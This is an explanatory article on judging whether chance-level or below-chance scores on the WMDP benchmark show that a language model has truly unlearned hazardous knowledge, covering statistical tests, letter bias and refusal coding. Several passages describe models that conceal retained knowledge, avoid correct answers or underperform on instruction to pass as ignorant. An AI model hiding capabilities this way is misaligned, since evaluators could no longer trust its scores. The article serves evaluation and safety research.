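# Interpreting chance-level and below-chance accuracy after knowledge unlearning

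## What a multiple-choice score says about unlearned knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained large language model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. It first drew interest because privacy rules can require a company to delete a person's data after a model has learned from it. Researchers have since applied it to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Retraining from scratch without the relevant texts would cleanly exclude such knowledge, but this is impractical at the scale of current models. An unlearning method instead adjusts the finished model, here called the base model, using a forget set, which contains the texts or questions whose content is to be removed.

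The words "no longer has, or no longer shows" cover both removal, in which the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) no longer carry the information, and suppression, in which the weights still carry it but the model does not show it. The two can look the same in the model's answers, which are what most evaluations measure. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice test on the subject and reports its accuracy. With four options, answers unrelated to which option is correct are right 25% of the time on average, which is called the chance level. A drop from 64% to about 25% could reflect either removal or suppression, so the score alone does not show that the model has forgotten the subject.

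### The WMDP questions

Much of this work relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-option questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. There are 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The set is a proxy because a public list of questions and answers about actual weapons would itself be dangerous. Its questions instead cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading, so the writers asked about such parts.

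Some evidence supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

### From a model's output to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so whoever runs a multiple-choice test must decide how to turn those probabilities into an answer.

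WMDP is usually scored by letter. The prompt contains a line naming the subject, then the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The scoring program compares only the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, for the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. A model whose most probable continuation is a refusal or nonsense therefore still gets a letter for every question, and the final score doesn't show that it would have written something else.

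Text scoring selects the option whose full text is most probable after the question. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long options tend to score lower. A common correction is to score an answer a of |a| tokens to a question q as P(a | q)^(1/|a|). *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure on a separate test about fictitious authors. The correction can change which option is selected. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with probability 0.7 each. Their raw probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.12, so text scoring selects the short option. After the correction, the values are 0.5 and 0.7, so it selects the long one.

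Papers do not always make clear which rule they used. *EvoMU* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for unlearning methods, reports choosing the "highest-likelihood option", which could refer to the likelihood of the option's letter or of its text.

Whatever rule is used to select the model's option, accuracy is the number of questions on which that option matches the answer key (the list of correct letters), divided by the number of questions. It doesn't show which wrong option the model chose, how close the choice was, or whether the errors cluster in one subject or under one letter.

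### How 25% came to mean "forgotten"

Along with the questions, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a few layers of the model so that, on hazardous text, the activations (the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next) grow larger and move towards a fixed random direction. The activations then carry little usable information to the later layers. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the base model.

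They tried RMU on three models and also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check whether RMU had damaged knowledge it was meant to keep. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
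| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These drops are striking and selective. The team did not apply RMU to chemistry, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, so the model had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues describe the Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B results as near random, but 31.2% of 1,273 questions is about 397 correct answers, compared with about 318 expected by chance.

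The Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, was blunter. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, put the scores at random chance and described unlearning as taking hazardous knowledge out of the model altogether. (The announcement concerns the first release, with 4,157 questions and a method named CUT; the smaller set and RMU replaced them.)

Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They concede that accuracy cannot show full removal, because a model may keep the knowledge and refuse to answer. RMU changes only three layers, so they allow that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they ran further tests for that reason.

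### Closest to chance, or as low as possible

Later papers took over the benchmark without agreeing on what a good score is.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that a model that has unlearned a subject should do as well on it as random guessing, so accuracy close to 25% indicates success. Their method, embedding-corrupted prompts, alters the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. A separate classifier checks each prompt, and if the prompt falls within the subject to be unlearned, the system adds noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Across five models and all three parts of WMDP, the resulting scores range from 23.2% to 27.0%.

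Other papers treat lower accuracy as better, no matter how low it falls. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the chance level as 25% but still equates lower accuracy with more successful forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) justifies this by saying that a lower score means the model is less able to recall the targeted knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) ranks its own method above RMU partly because its WMDP accuracy is lower. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger forgetting but also presents a result close to chance as the achievement.

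The rule gives odd results when a paper builds it into a formula. *EvoMU* reports 1 minus accuracy as its forgetting score, with larger values better. A model at chance gets 0.75 and a model at 10% accuracy gets 0.90. To get the perfect score of 1, a model must answer all 1,273 biology questions wrongly, and not knowing the answers doesn't help it do that. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines biology and cybersecurity accuracy into one number, the square root of the average of the two squared accuracies. Two accuracies of 25% give a combined score of 25%, but so do 10% in biology and about 34% in cybersecurity, a worrying result that the combined score hides.

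Ranking methods by how close they score to 25% gives the same order as ranking them by lowest score, as long as every score stays above 25%. When scores fall below 25%, the two rankings can differ. On economics questions from MMLU, Liu and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B scored 27.3% after RMU and 20.6% with embedding-corrupted prompts. RMU did better by distance from 25% (2.3 points against 4.4), but corrupted prompts gave the lower score. Liu and colleagues call their result perfect unlearning, which is hard to reconcile with the target they set themselves.

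Below chance, it is hard to defend treating a lower score as a better unlearning result. Losing knowledge can reduce accuracy to chance, but not reliably below it. Reliably lower accuracy requires something else, such as answer avoidance, where the model selects the correct option less often than chance because its choices depend on which option is correct. A leaderboard that always treats lower scores as better will rank such a model above one that has lost the knowledge.

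Aiming at 25% also has a weakness, because it assumes that an ignorant model would score 25% on these particular questions. *SHRED* (2026) examines whether WMDP's questions depend on the texts the benchmark supplies for unlearning. It searches those texts for keywords of seven or more characters from each correct answer. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The method is crude, but its errors mostly overstate the overlap. If much of the tested knowledge comes from elsewhere, perfect deletion of the supplied texts would not bring the score to 25%. Some questions are also harmless, so *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) puts the realistic floor for cybersecurity at about 30%. A better baseline than 25% would be the score of a filtered model, trained from scratch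 without texts on the subject.

### Four ways to score 25%

Even with a perfect set of questions, the step from "25%" to "forgotten" is a mistake in logic. Let R be the letter that a model gives and Y the correct letter. Accuracy is the probability that they agree:

P(R = Y) = P(R = A, Y = A) + P(R = B, Y = B) + P(R = C, Y = C) + P(R = D, Y = D).

Suppose the model has no knowledge of the subject and the options offer no other cue to the right answer. Then the model's response R and the correct letter Y are independent, and each term in the sum becomes a product such as P(R = A) × P(Y = A). If each letter is correct for a quarter of the questions, the sum is ¼ × [P(R = A) + P(R = B) + P(R = C) + P(R = D)], which equals the chance score of ¼ whatever letters the model prefers.

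A model can score 25% on four-choice questions even when its answers depend heavily on which option is correct. In a table showing the share of questions with each combination of chosen and correct option, accuracy is the sum of the four diagonal cells, and many different tables have a diagonal that sums to 25%.

Take a test of 400 questions with a balanced key, half of them from one group of subject areas and half from another, and four respondents:

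| Respondent | Correct in first group (of 200) | Correct in second group (of 200) | Total (of 400) | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser: picks uniformly at random | about 50 | about 50 | about 100 | none |
| Always-A: answers A every time | 50 | 50 | 100 | impossible to tell |
| Concealer: knows every answer and gives it a quarter of the time | 50 | 50 | 100 | complete |
| Patchy: knows the first group, where it scores 40%, and avoids the right answer in the second, where it scores 10% | 80 | 20 | 100 | at least the first group |

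The table assumes that the answer key is also balanced within each group. All four models score 25%, but only the Guesser fits the usual interpretation of that score.

Always-A has an extreme letter bias, a preference for an option label whatever text stands beside it. It could be an expert or a novice, since its answers do not depend on the questions. A tally of the letters would show this bias, and a breakdown by subject would show Patchy's uneven accuracy. Getting only 20 right out of 200 in its weak half takes some information about which option to avoid, so Patchy may well have information about both halves.

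Suppose the Concealer gives the right answer with probability ¼, choosing at random when to do so, and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options. Each wrong option then has probability ¾ × ⅓ = ¼, so on every question the Concealer is equally likely to pick any of the four options, just like the Guesser. A larger sample or better statistics on the same test would not separate them, so a different kind of test is needed.

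Systems like the Concealer, with full knowledge and chance scores, already exist. Two methods suppress knowledge by design and leave the model's weights unchanged. The first, by Liu and colleagues, uses a classifier and embedding-corrupted prompts. Zephyr-7B scores 24.7% on biology with the classifier in place and 64.2% without it. Liu and colleagues aim to match outputs, and they list as a limitation that anyone holding the weights can bypass the classifier. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs, which lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%.

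If nobody has tampered with a model, a score of 25% is fairly good evidence of ignorance, because little else would make a knowledgeable model do so badly (an odd prompt or a strong letter bias might). After unlearning, the same score is much weaker evidence, because somebody has been trying to produce a low score. Liu and colleagues tune the strength of their noise to close the gap to a target value, and they note that the target may be random guessing. In that case, a score near 25% shows that the tuning worked, but not whether the knowledge is gone or merely inaccessible.

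The score is still useful. Li and colleagues chose it with an attacker in mind who can send prompts to a company's model and see its outputs but cannot access its internals. Poor answers to plain questions are a real obstacle for that attacker, and the score measures them fairly directly.

### Removal as zero shared information

Removal has to be defined without reference to scores. Deeb and Roger (2024) give such a definition in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, using the founding year of the World Health Organization as an example. The year was 1948, but in a second, imaginary world it was 1949, and the training data there gave that date. Developers in both worlds train a model and then unlearn the fact. If unlearning has removed it, the weights may still differ because training involves randomness, but nobody should be able to tell from them which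 world they came from.

In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, treated as a random variable with the values 1948 and 1949. The weights after the initial training are θ, which is random too, as it depends on Y. The unlearning method U turns θ into U(θ). The method has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who considers the two years equally likely starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the unlearned weights settle the matter, the mutual information is one bit. If the best possible analysis of the weights yields the right year three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits. At zero, the analyst might as well toss a coin.

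The definition also shows why removing knowledge implies chance accuracy, but chance accuracy doesn't imply that the knowledge was removed. A model's answers come from its weights, so they cannot contain more information about Y than the weights do. If the weights contain none, neither do the answers, and accuracy falls to chance. But the answers can also contain no information about Y when the weights still do. The Concealer's answers share no information with the key, although inspecting its internal state would reveal the whole key. Patchy also fails the definition, and its avoidance of correct answers counts against it just as much as its correct answers do.

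Nobody can compute I(U(θ), Y) for a real model, because that would require training many models in worlds with different histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly by retraining the unlearned model on some of the facts and checking whether others come back.

They also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it began a million years ago, and no one would want unlearning to destroy that general knowledge. But general knowledge doesn't help in choosing between 1948 and 1949, so any trace of the answer in the weights must come from the fact itself.

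Many WMDP questions do not meet this condition. Deeb and Roger judged the original set unsuitable for their own evaluation because some questions test a skill and others draw on the same information, so they built a filtered version. When general biology narrows four options to two, a model that never saw the hazardous texts would get about half of such questions right on average by guessing.

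## Deciding whether a score is at, above or below chance

A model that scores 27% on a four-option test may have kept some knowledge, or it may have scored above 25% by chance. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how far chance alone can move a score from 25%, which depends on the source of the randomness.

### The model does not guess

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes letter scoring as taking the model's greedy prediction, which is the most probable letter, with no random draw. A chance score therefore doesn't mean that the model chose among four letters at random. The same prompt produces the same letter each time, except when small numerical differences between machines change the result. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared one model's answers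 across devices and found that 20 of 2,358 differed.

The randomness therefore has to come from the test, specifically from the position of the correct option. The null hypothesis is that the model's letter is independent of the correct letter. If the correct option is placed under A, B, C or D at random, separately for each question, a model that chooses by letter alone has a ¼ probability of being right each time. Its number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, whatever letters it prefers.

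Test writers do not usually place answers this way, so an evaluator should shuffle the options of every question before running the model, then score its answers against the new key. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) kept the test's original option order and lists this as a limitation.

Shuffling the answer options does not guarantee that an ignorant model will score at chance, because some models favour a particular text and choose it wherever it appears. For these models, the binomial argument also requires that the favoured texts be correct no more often than the others. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 WMDP biology questions correctly under all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of them, it did so even when the prompt left out the question. Such cues in the options can raise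 an ignorant model's score above 25%.

### A permutation test

The evaluator can also test the null hypothesis without a formula for the distribution. The evaluator keeps the model's answers fixed, shuffles the list of correct letters across the questions, and counts the matches, then repeats this 10,000 times to estimate how many matches occur when the answers and the key are unrelated. If b of the shuffles give at least as many matches as the real key, the p-value (the probability of a score at least this high under the null hypothesis) is (b + 1)/10,001. In a test for a score that is too low, b is the number of shuffles that give as many matches as the real key or fewer.

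The shuffled scores need not average 25%. If the model gives letter k in a share p_k of its answers, and k is correct in a share q_k of the questions, their average is

p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D.

The permutation test compares the model's real score with the score it would get on this answer key just from its tendency to pick certain letters. This is why it is safer than comparing the score with 25% when nobody has shuffled the answer options.

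Another approach is to reorder the options and ask the model again. *WOVEN* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, asks each question once per rotation of its options and gives credit only if the model answers every rotation correctly. With four options, it gives (¼)⁴, or 0.4%, as the maximum score for a model without knowledge. This limit holds for a model that chooses by letter, but a model that prefers the text of one option, wherever it appears, gets full credit whenever that option is correct. That would be a quarter of the time if its preferences were unrelated to the truth.

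Repeating each question with its answer options in a different order does not enlarge the sample much. With all 24 orders, 1,273 questions yield 30,552 answers, and the binomial formula would give a margin for luck of only about half a percentage point either side of 25%. But a model's answers to the same question tend to be correlated, so the number of questions still limits the precision.

### The range that luck allows

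With a shuffled key and n questions, about 95% of the scores that arise under the null hypothesis lie within

25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and its expected value. For the 1,273 biology questions, it is 1.21 percentage points, so the range extends 2.4 points on either side of 25%.

| Questions | 95% range | Correct answers |
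| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,987 (WMDP cybersecurity) | 23.1% to 26.9% | 459 to 534 |
| 1,273 (WMDP biology) | 22.6% to 27.4% | 288 to 348 |
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | 20.8% to 29.2% | 85 to 119 |
| 157 (a small subset) | 18.2% to 31.8% | 29 to 49 |

All six biology and cybersecurity scores that Li and colleagues report after RMU lie above these ranges.

The range relies on a bell-curve approximation. An exact binomial test adds up the probabilities themselves. The probability that at least x of n answers are right under the null hypothesis is

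P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) × (¼)^j × (¾)^(n−j), summed over j from x to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. For Zephyr-7B's 397 correct biology answers after RMU, this probability is below one in a million.

This is a one-sided test, suitable for an evaluator who asks only whether some knowledge still shows. An evaluator looking for answer avoidance would instead add up the probabilities of scores from 0 to x. A two-sided test counts departures from chance in both directions and suits an evaluator who would report either. The choice can determine whether a score counts as above chance. For example, 345 correct answers out of 1,273 (27.1%) give a p-value of about 0.046 in a one-sided test but about 0.09 in a two-sided one. The evaluator therefore has to choose the test before seeing the score.

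### Many models, many topics

At the usual 5% threshold, one test in twenty gives a false alarm when nothing is going on, and unlearning papers run a lot of tests. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, compare two versions of their own method, which makes a model refuse questions that match written rules, with five other methods. With two models and three WMDP subjects, that makes 42 scores after unlearning. If every one of them came from a model at chance, about two would still fall outside the 95% ranges. Were the tests independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 88%. (They share questions, so this is only a rough guide.)

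The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 42 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.0012. About 16 of Pan and Wang's scores lie above the ordinary ranges and none lies below. After the correction, only eight still differ from chance, and six of those are 38.5% or more, clearly above 25% even without a test. The lowest score, 23.0% in chemistry, is about 94 correct answers, compared with the 102 expected by chance. That difference is noise, so it doesn't justify ranking the method above one that scores 25%.

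Cacioli applied the same correction to a search for below-chance scores. He told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects, where chance is 10%. He ran a one-sided exact binomial test for each of the 12 combinations of model and subject, with a threshold of 0.01/12, or about 0.0008. None scored below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

With many tests, the Bonferroni correction can miss a real but modest departure from chance. This matters more for unlearning than in most fields, because missing a departure makes the unlearning look successful.

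### Showing that a score is close to chance

"Not significantly different from chance" is a weak claim because using fewer questions makes it easier to reach. With 50 questions, the 95% range for random guessing runs from 13% to 37%. A model that gets 18 right (36%) would still count as not significantly different from chance, although it may well know several of the answers.

A claim that the model is at chance needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes a margin, say 3 points either side of 25%. The null hypothesis is now that the model's true accuracy lies outside the margin, and the data have to reject it in both directions. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval around the observed score and checking that all of it lies between 22% and 28%. (The interval is 90% because each direction gets its own one-sided test at 5%.)

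With 1,273 questions, the interval extends about 2 points either side of the score, so a model passes only if it scores between about 24% and 26%. With 408 questions, it extends 3.5 points either side, so no model can pass, even with a score of exactly 25%. A test with a 3-point margin needs at least 564 questions.

Seo and Kim study a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked text over several steps, and they suppress certain directions in its activations. In one comparison, they suppressed either directions matched to the stage of writing or deliberately mismatched ones. Cybersecurity accuracy was 0.70 points lower with matching than with mismatching, with a 95% interval from 1.76 points lower to 0.25 points higher. They conclude that this result neither establishes a benefit from matching nor shows that the two versions are equivalent.

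The score from their strongest setting does pass, or would if tested this way. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 25.36% on 1,987 questions, with a 90% interval of about 23.8% to 27.0%.

How wide a margin is acceptable depends on how much knowledge it lets through. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gives them, and is right on a quarter of the rest. Its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

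An accuracy of 27.4% therefore corresponds to k = 0.024/0.75, or about 3% of the questions. The next table gives the same calculation for a model that scores exactly 25%, using the upper end of its 95% interval. It also gives the half-width of the 90% interval for the equivalence test.

| Questions | Half-width of 90% interval | Known and answered, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,987 | 1.6 points | 2.5% (about 50 questions) |
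| 1,273 | 2.0 points | 3.2% (about 40) |
| 408 | 3.5 points | 5.6% (about 23) |
| 157 | 5.7 points | 9.0% (about 14) |

A model that scores closer to the upper limit for chance could retain more knowledge. A score of 27.4% on the biology questions is still "not significantly different from chance", but its confidence interval reaches almost 30%, the accuracy expected if the model knows the answers to 6.5% of the questions and guesses the rest.

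Whether forty biology questions are tolerable depends on which forty they are. The formula counts only knowledge that appears in the model's answers, so the Concealer, which has all of the knowledge, would pass any equivalence test with enough questions.

### Answers that are not letters

Letter scoring always yields a letter, but an evaluator who reads what the model writes will also find refusals, blanks and gibberish, especially after unlearning. Evaluators commonly count these as wrong, leave them out as missing, or give each a quarter of a point.

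In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave each answer that was not a bare letter 25% credit, the chance rate. They looked at the first token Zephyr-7B produced on WMDP biology questions after RMU. Only about 40% of the answers were a bare letter, and about 40% of those were right. The overall score is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.31, in line with the roughly 30% they report. In a more extreme case from Seo and Kim, the model at one strong setting gave valid answers to only 4 of 100 cybersecurity questions, got 3 of them right, and left 91 blank.

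| Unreadable answers count as | Jang and colleagues, RMU | Seo and Kim, strong suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | about 16% | 3% |
| missing | about 40% | 75% (3 of 4) |
| a quarter right | about 31% | 27% |

Each column describes one model, whose score is well below chance, far above it or a little above it, depending on the coding. The low scores come from the model failing to choose an option rather than choosing wrong ones, so they are not evidence of answer avoidance. For the high scores, the questions that a damaged model still answers readably may be the ones it can still answer correctly, which would make them an unfair sample of the test.

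The credit pulls the score towards 25% and also makes it less variable, since a fixed quarter of a point involves no luck. If 60% of 1,273 answers get the credit, the 95% range shrinks from 2.4 points either side of 25% to about 1.5, so the ordinary range is too wide.

Pan and Wang do something similar but draw a random letter for each refused question. The expected score is the same as with the credit, but the actual score again depends partly on luck. This also means a score near 25% mostly measures how often the model refused. On Qwen3-14B, one version of their method refused 91.1% of the biology questions and scored 28.9%. Random letters account for about 22.8 points. The other 6.1 come from the 8.9% of questions that the model answered itself, so it got roughly 70% of those right, not far below its 79.6% accuracy before unlearning.

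Letter scoring avoids the coding problem because it always picks a letter, but this hides whether the model would have answered at all. On the same 100 questions in the table, Seo and Kim's model got 27% with letter scoring. The four letters together had a median probability of 0.22%, compared with 97.97% in the base model, so the scoring program was picking the largest of four tiny numbers. For 24 of the 27 questions it marked right, the model wrote nothing when left to write its own answer.

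Adding an option to decline can also reveal behavior that is hidden when a model must pick one of the lettered answers. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth choice, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP biology questions and selected among the choices by the probability of their text. The original model chose the fifth option for 12.4% of the questions, compared with 94.2% after unlearning with a method called NPO. If that option counts as wrong, the unlearned model cannot score above about 6%.

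No coding is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to choose one in advance, report the share of unreadable answers, and recalculate the score with the other codings. Cacioli left refusals out of his main analysis, repeated it with refusals counted as wrong, and got the same result. If the conclusion changes with the coding, as it does for both models in the table, the multiple-choice score can't show whether the model is at chance.

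### What one letter scores on a real key

A model that always answers with the same letter scores that letter's share of the answer key. On a four-option test with unshuffled answers, that share can be far from 25%, and a binomial test against 25% will then give a significant result for a model that has shown no knowledge.

A model that gives the same answer to almost every question can score well below chance without avoiding correct answers. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) tested a small model whose weights they had reduced to three possible values. It scored 22.97% on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. With so many questions the standard error is only 0.37 points, so the score is more than five standard errors below 25%. The model had answered A to 13,852 of the questions. Even if A was the correct answer to all of the other 190,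 it was correct for no more than 24.3% of the full set, so the model scored below 25% because the answer key contained too few As.

Other answer keys are less even. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question test for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, has A as the correct answer 63 times, B 47, C 48 and D 42. Always answering A scores 31.5%, just above the 95% range for 200 questions (19% to 31%), and always answering D scores 21%. *RippleBench* (2025) generated a much larger set of questions on topics drawn from WMDP biology, and the correct answer is A for 10.2% of them, B for 37.6%, C for 44.1% and D for 8.1%. An unlearned model that always gives the same letter could therefore score as low as 8% or as high as 44% on it, depending on the letter.

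There seems to be no published tally of the correct letters in WMDP's own keys. The answers are public, though, so an evaluator can count them in a few lines of code and should do so before testing anything. An invented key for 1,273 questions shows what to look for:

| Letter | Times correct | Score of always giving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 280 | 22.0% |
| B | 330 | 25.9% |
| C | 345 | 27.1% |
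| D | 318 | 25.0% |

A model that always answers A would score 22.0%, below the 95% range of 22.6% to 27.4%, even though this answer key doesn't look badly unbalanced. A model that answers A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, regardless of the question, would score on average 0.7 × 22.0% + 0.3 × 27.1% = 23.5%.

Malik and colleagues now credit a model with ability on a test only if its accuracy exceeds both chance and the share of the most common correct answer by two standard errors, and its balanced accuracy also exceeds chance by two standard errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of four accuracies, one for the questions whose correct answer is A, one for B, and so on. A model that always says A gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other three, which averages to 25% however often each letter is correct. The rule is for detecting ability, so an evaluator who suspects a below-chance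 score would have to reverse it and compare the score with the share of the rarest correct answer.

### Breaking the score down by topic

An overall score at chance can combine topics above chance with topics below it. For example, *ViSTA* (2026), a paper on models that interpret clinical measurements, reports a baseline that sees no patient data and answers every question in a category with the same letter. Across 2,200 questions in 11 categories, the baseline averages 25.55%, but its category scores range from 21.0% to 30.5%.

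None of those departures from 25% is meaningful by itself, because random guessing usually scores between 19% and 31% on 200 questions. Scores also vary across topics when the answer key is uneven and the model favors one letter. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) lists how often each letter is correct in the subjects of a large four-option test, and B is correct for 21.65% of the physics questions and 28.26% of the real estate questions. A model that always answers B would therefore score higher on real estate than on physics, whatever it knows about either. The breakdown by topic needs either a shuffled key or a permutation test that shuffles the key within each topic.

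Accuracy can also differ between topics because unlearning targeted only one of them. In one setting, Seo and Kim's model scored 25.36% in cybersecurity, the targeted subject, but 50.75% in biology and 34.31% in chemistry. The overall accuracy on all 3,668 questions would be about 35%, and a reader could not tell from it that cybersecurity was at chance while biology was far above it.

Testing each topic separately costs precision, since every topic has fewer questions, and it calls for a correction for the number of topics. An alternative is to combine the departures in a way that stops them from cancelling. For each topic t with n_t questions and x_t correct answers, the evaluator squares the distance from the expected count, divides by the variance and adds up the results:

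Σ (x_t − n_t/4)² / (n_t × 3/16).

With a shuffled key and no knowledge, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per topic. Patchy answers 80 of 200 questions correctly in one group and 20 of 200 in the other. A binomial test on the total detects no difference from chance, but each group adds 24 to the sum. A sum of 48 with two degrees of freedom would arise by luck less than once in ten billion tests.

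## Checking whether letters or positions drive the score

A model that always answers A scores 25% on a four-option test with a balanced answer key, regardless of what knowledge it contains. Few models are that extreme, but a milder bias toward a letter or list position can determine the answer when the model has only weak evidence for the right one. Unlearning may weaken that evidence while leaving the bias intact.

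### How a preference overrides evidence

Take an invented model that still has some evidence on every question. The evidence adds 1 to the log-probability of the correct option, and a letter bias adds 3 to that of A. (The model then rescales the four probabilities so that they sum to 1, which doesn't change their order.) The four scores depend on where the correct text stands:

| Correct text under | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
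| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A |

The model always answers A, so it scores 25% when each letter is correct equally often. When C is correct, for instance, the model assigns a probability of 81% to A, 11% to C, and 4% each to B and D.

To cancel the bias, the evaluator asks each question four times, moving every option one place along each time, so that each text appears once under each letter and receives the bonus for A once. The correct text averages (3 + 4 × 1)/4 = 1.75, and each wrong text averages 3/4 = 0.75. Rescaling subtracts the same amount from all four options within a rotation, so the correct text still averages 1 more than each wrong text. It therefore ranks first on every question, and accuracy rises from 25% to 100%.

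This only works with probabilities. An evaluator who records only the chosen letters will see that each answer text was picked in one of the four rotations, so the texts tie.

The bias affects the score here because it is larger than the evidence. If the evidence had been 5 before unlearning, the same model with the same bias would have answered every question correctly, and its accuracy would not have revealed the bias. Unlearning that cut the evidence from 5 to 1 would lower the score from 100% to 25% while leaving enough information to answer every question.

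*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. On easy questions, the models' choices roughly followed the answer key. On hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as expected, wherever A appeared in the list. A model with no evidence would presumably fall back on its preferences too, so lopsided answers after unlearning could reflect either real ignorance or hidden knowledge.

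### Separating letters from places

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of these preferences. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question.

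They began by moving the correct answer to the same place in every MMLU question. A model that chose by content alone would score the same each time. These are three of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Original order | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
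| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B overtakes GPT-3.5-turbo if the right answer is always A, and trails it by about 20 points if the right answer is always D.

In an ordinary prompt, A is always the first option, so this experiment can't show whether a model favours the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because any letter could then appear in any position, only letter bias could make the model favour one letter over another. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model choose among the option texts, which left only position bias.

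They measured the bias as the standard deviation of recall across the answer letters. The recall of A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right, and likewise for the other letters. The standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well wherever the correct answer is placed. Unlike a plain count of the letters the model chooses, this measure doesn't make an uneven answer key look like a preference.

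For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the ordinary prompt, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels. Removing the labels also greatly reduced the standard deviation for most of the other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias is the main cause and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks.

The second half of that comparison is harder to interpret than the first, because removing the labels also changes how the model answers. It has to produce or rate whole texts instead of a letter. For the open models, this meant switching from letter scoring to text scoring. Some of the improvement could come from that switch, and a few models did not improve. For example, the spread for Llama-2-13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6 points.

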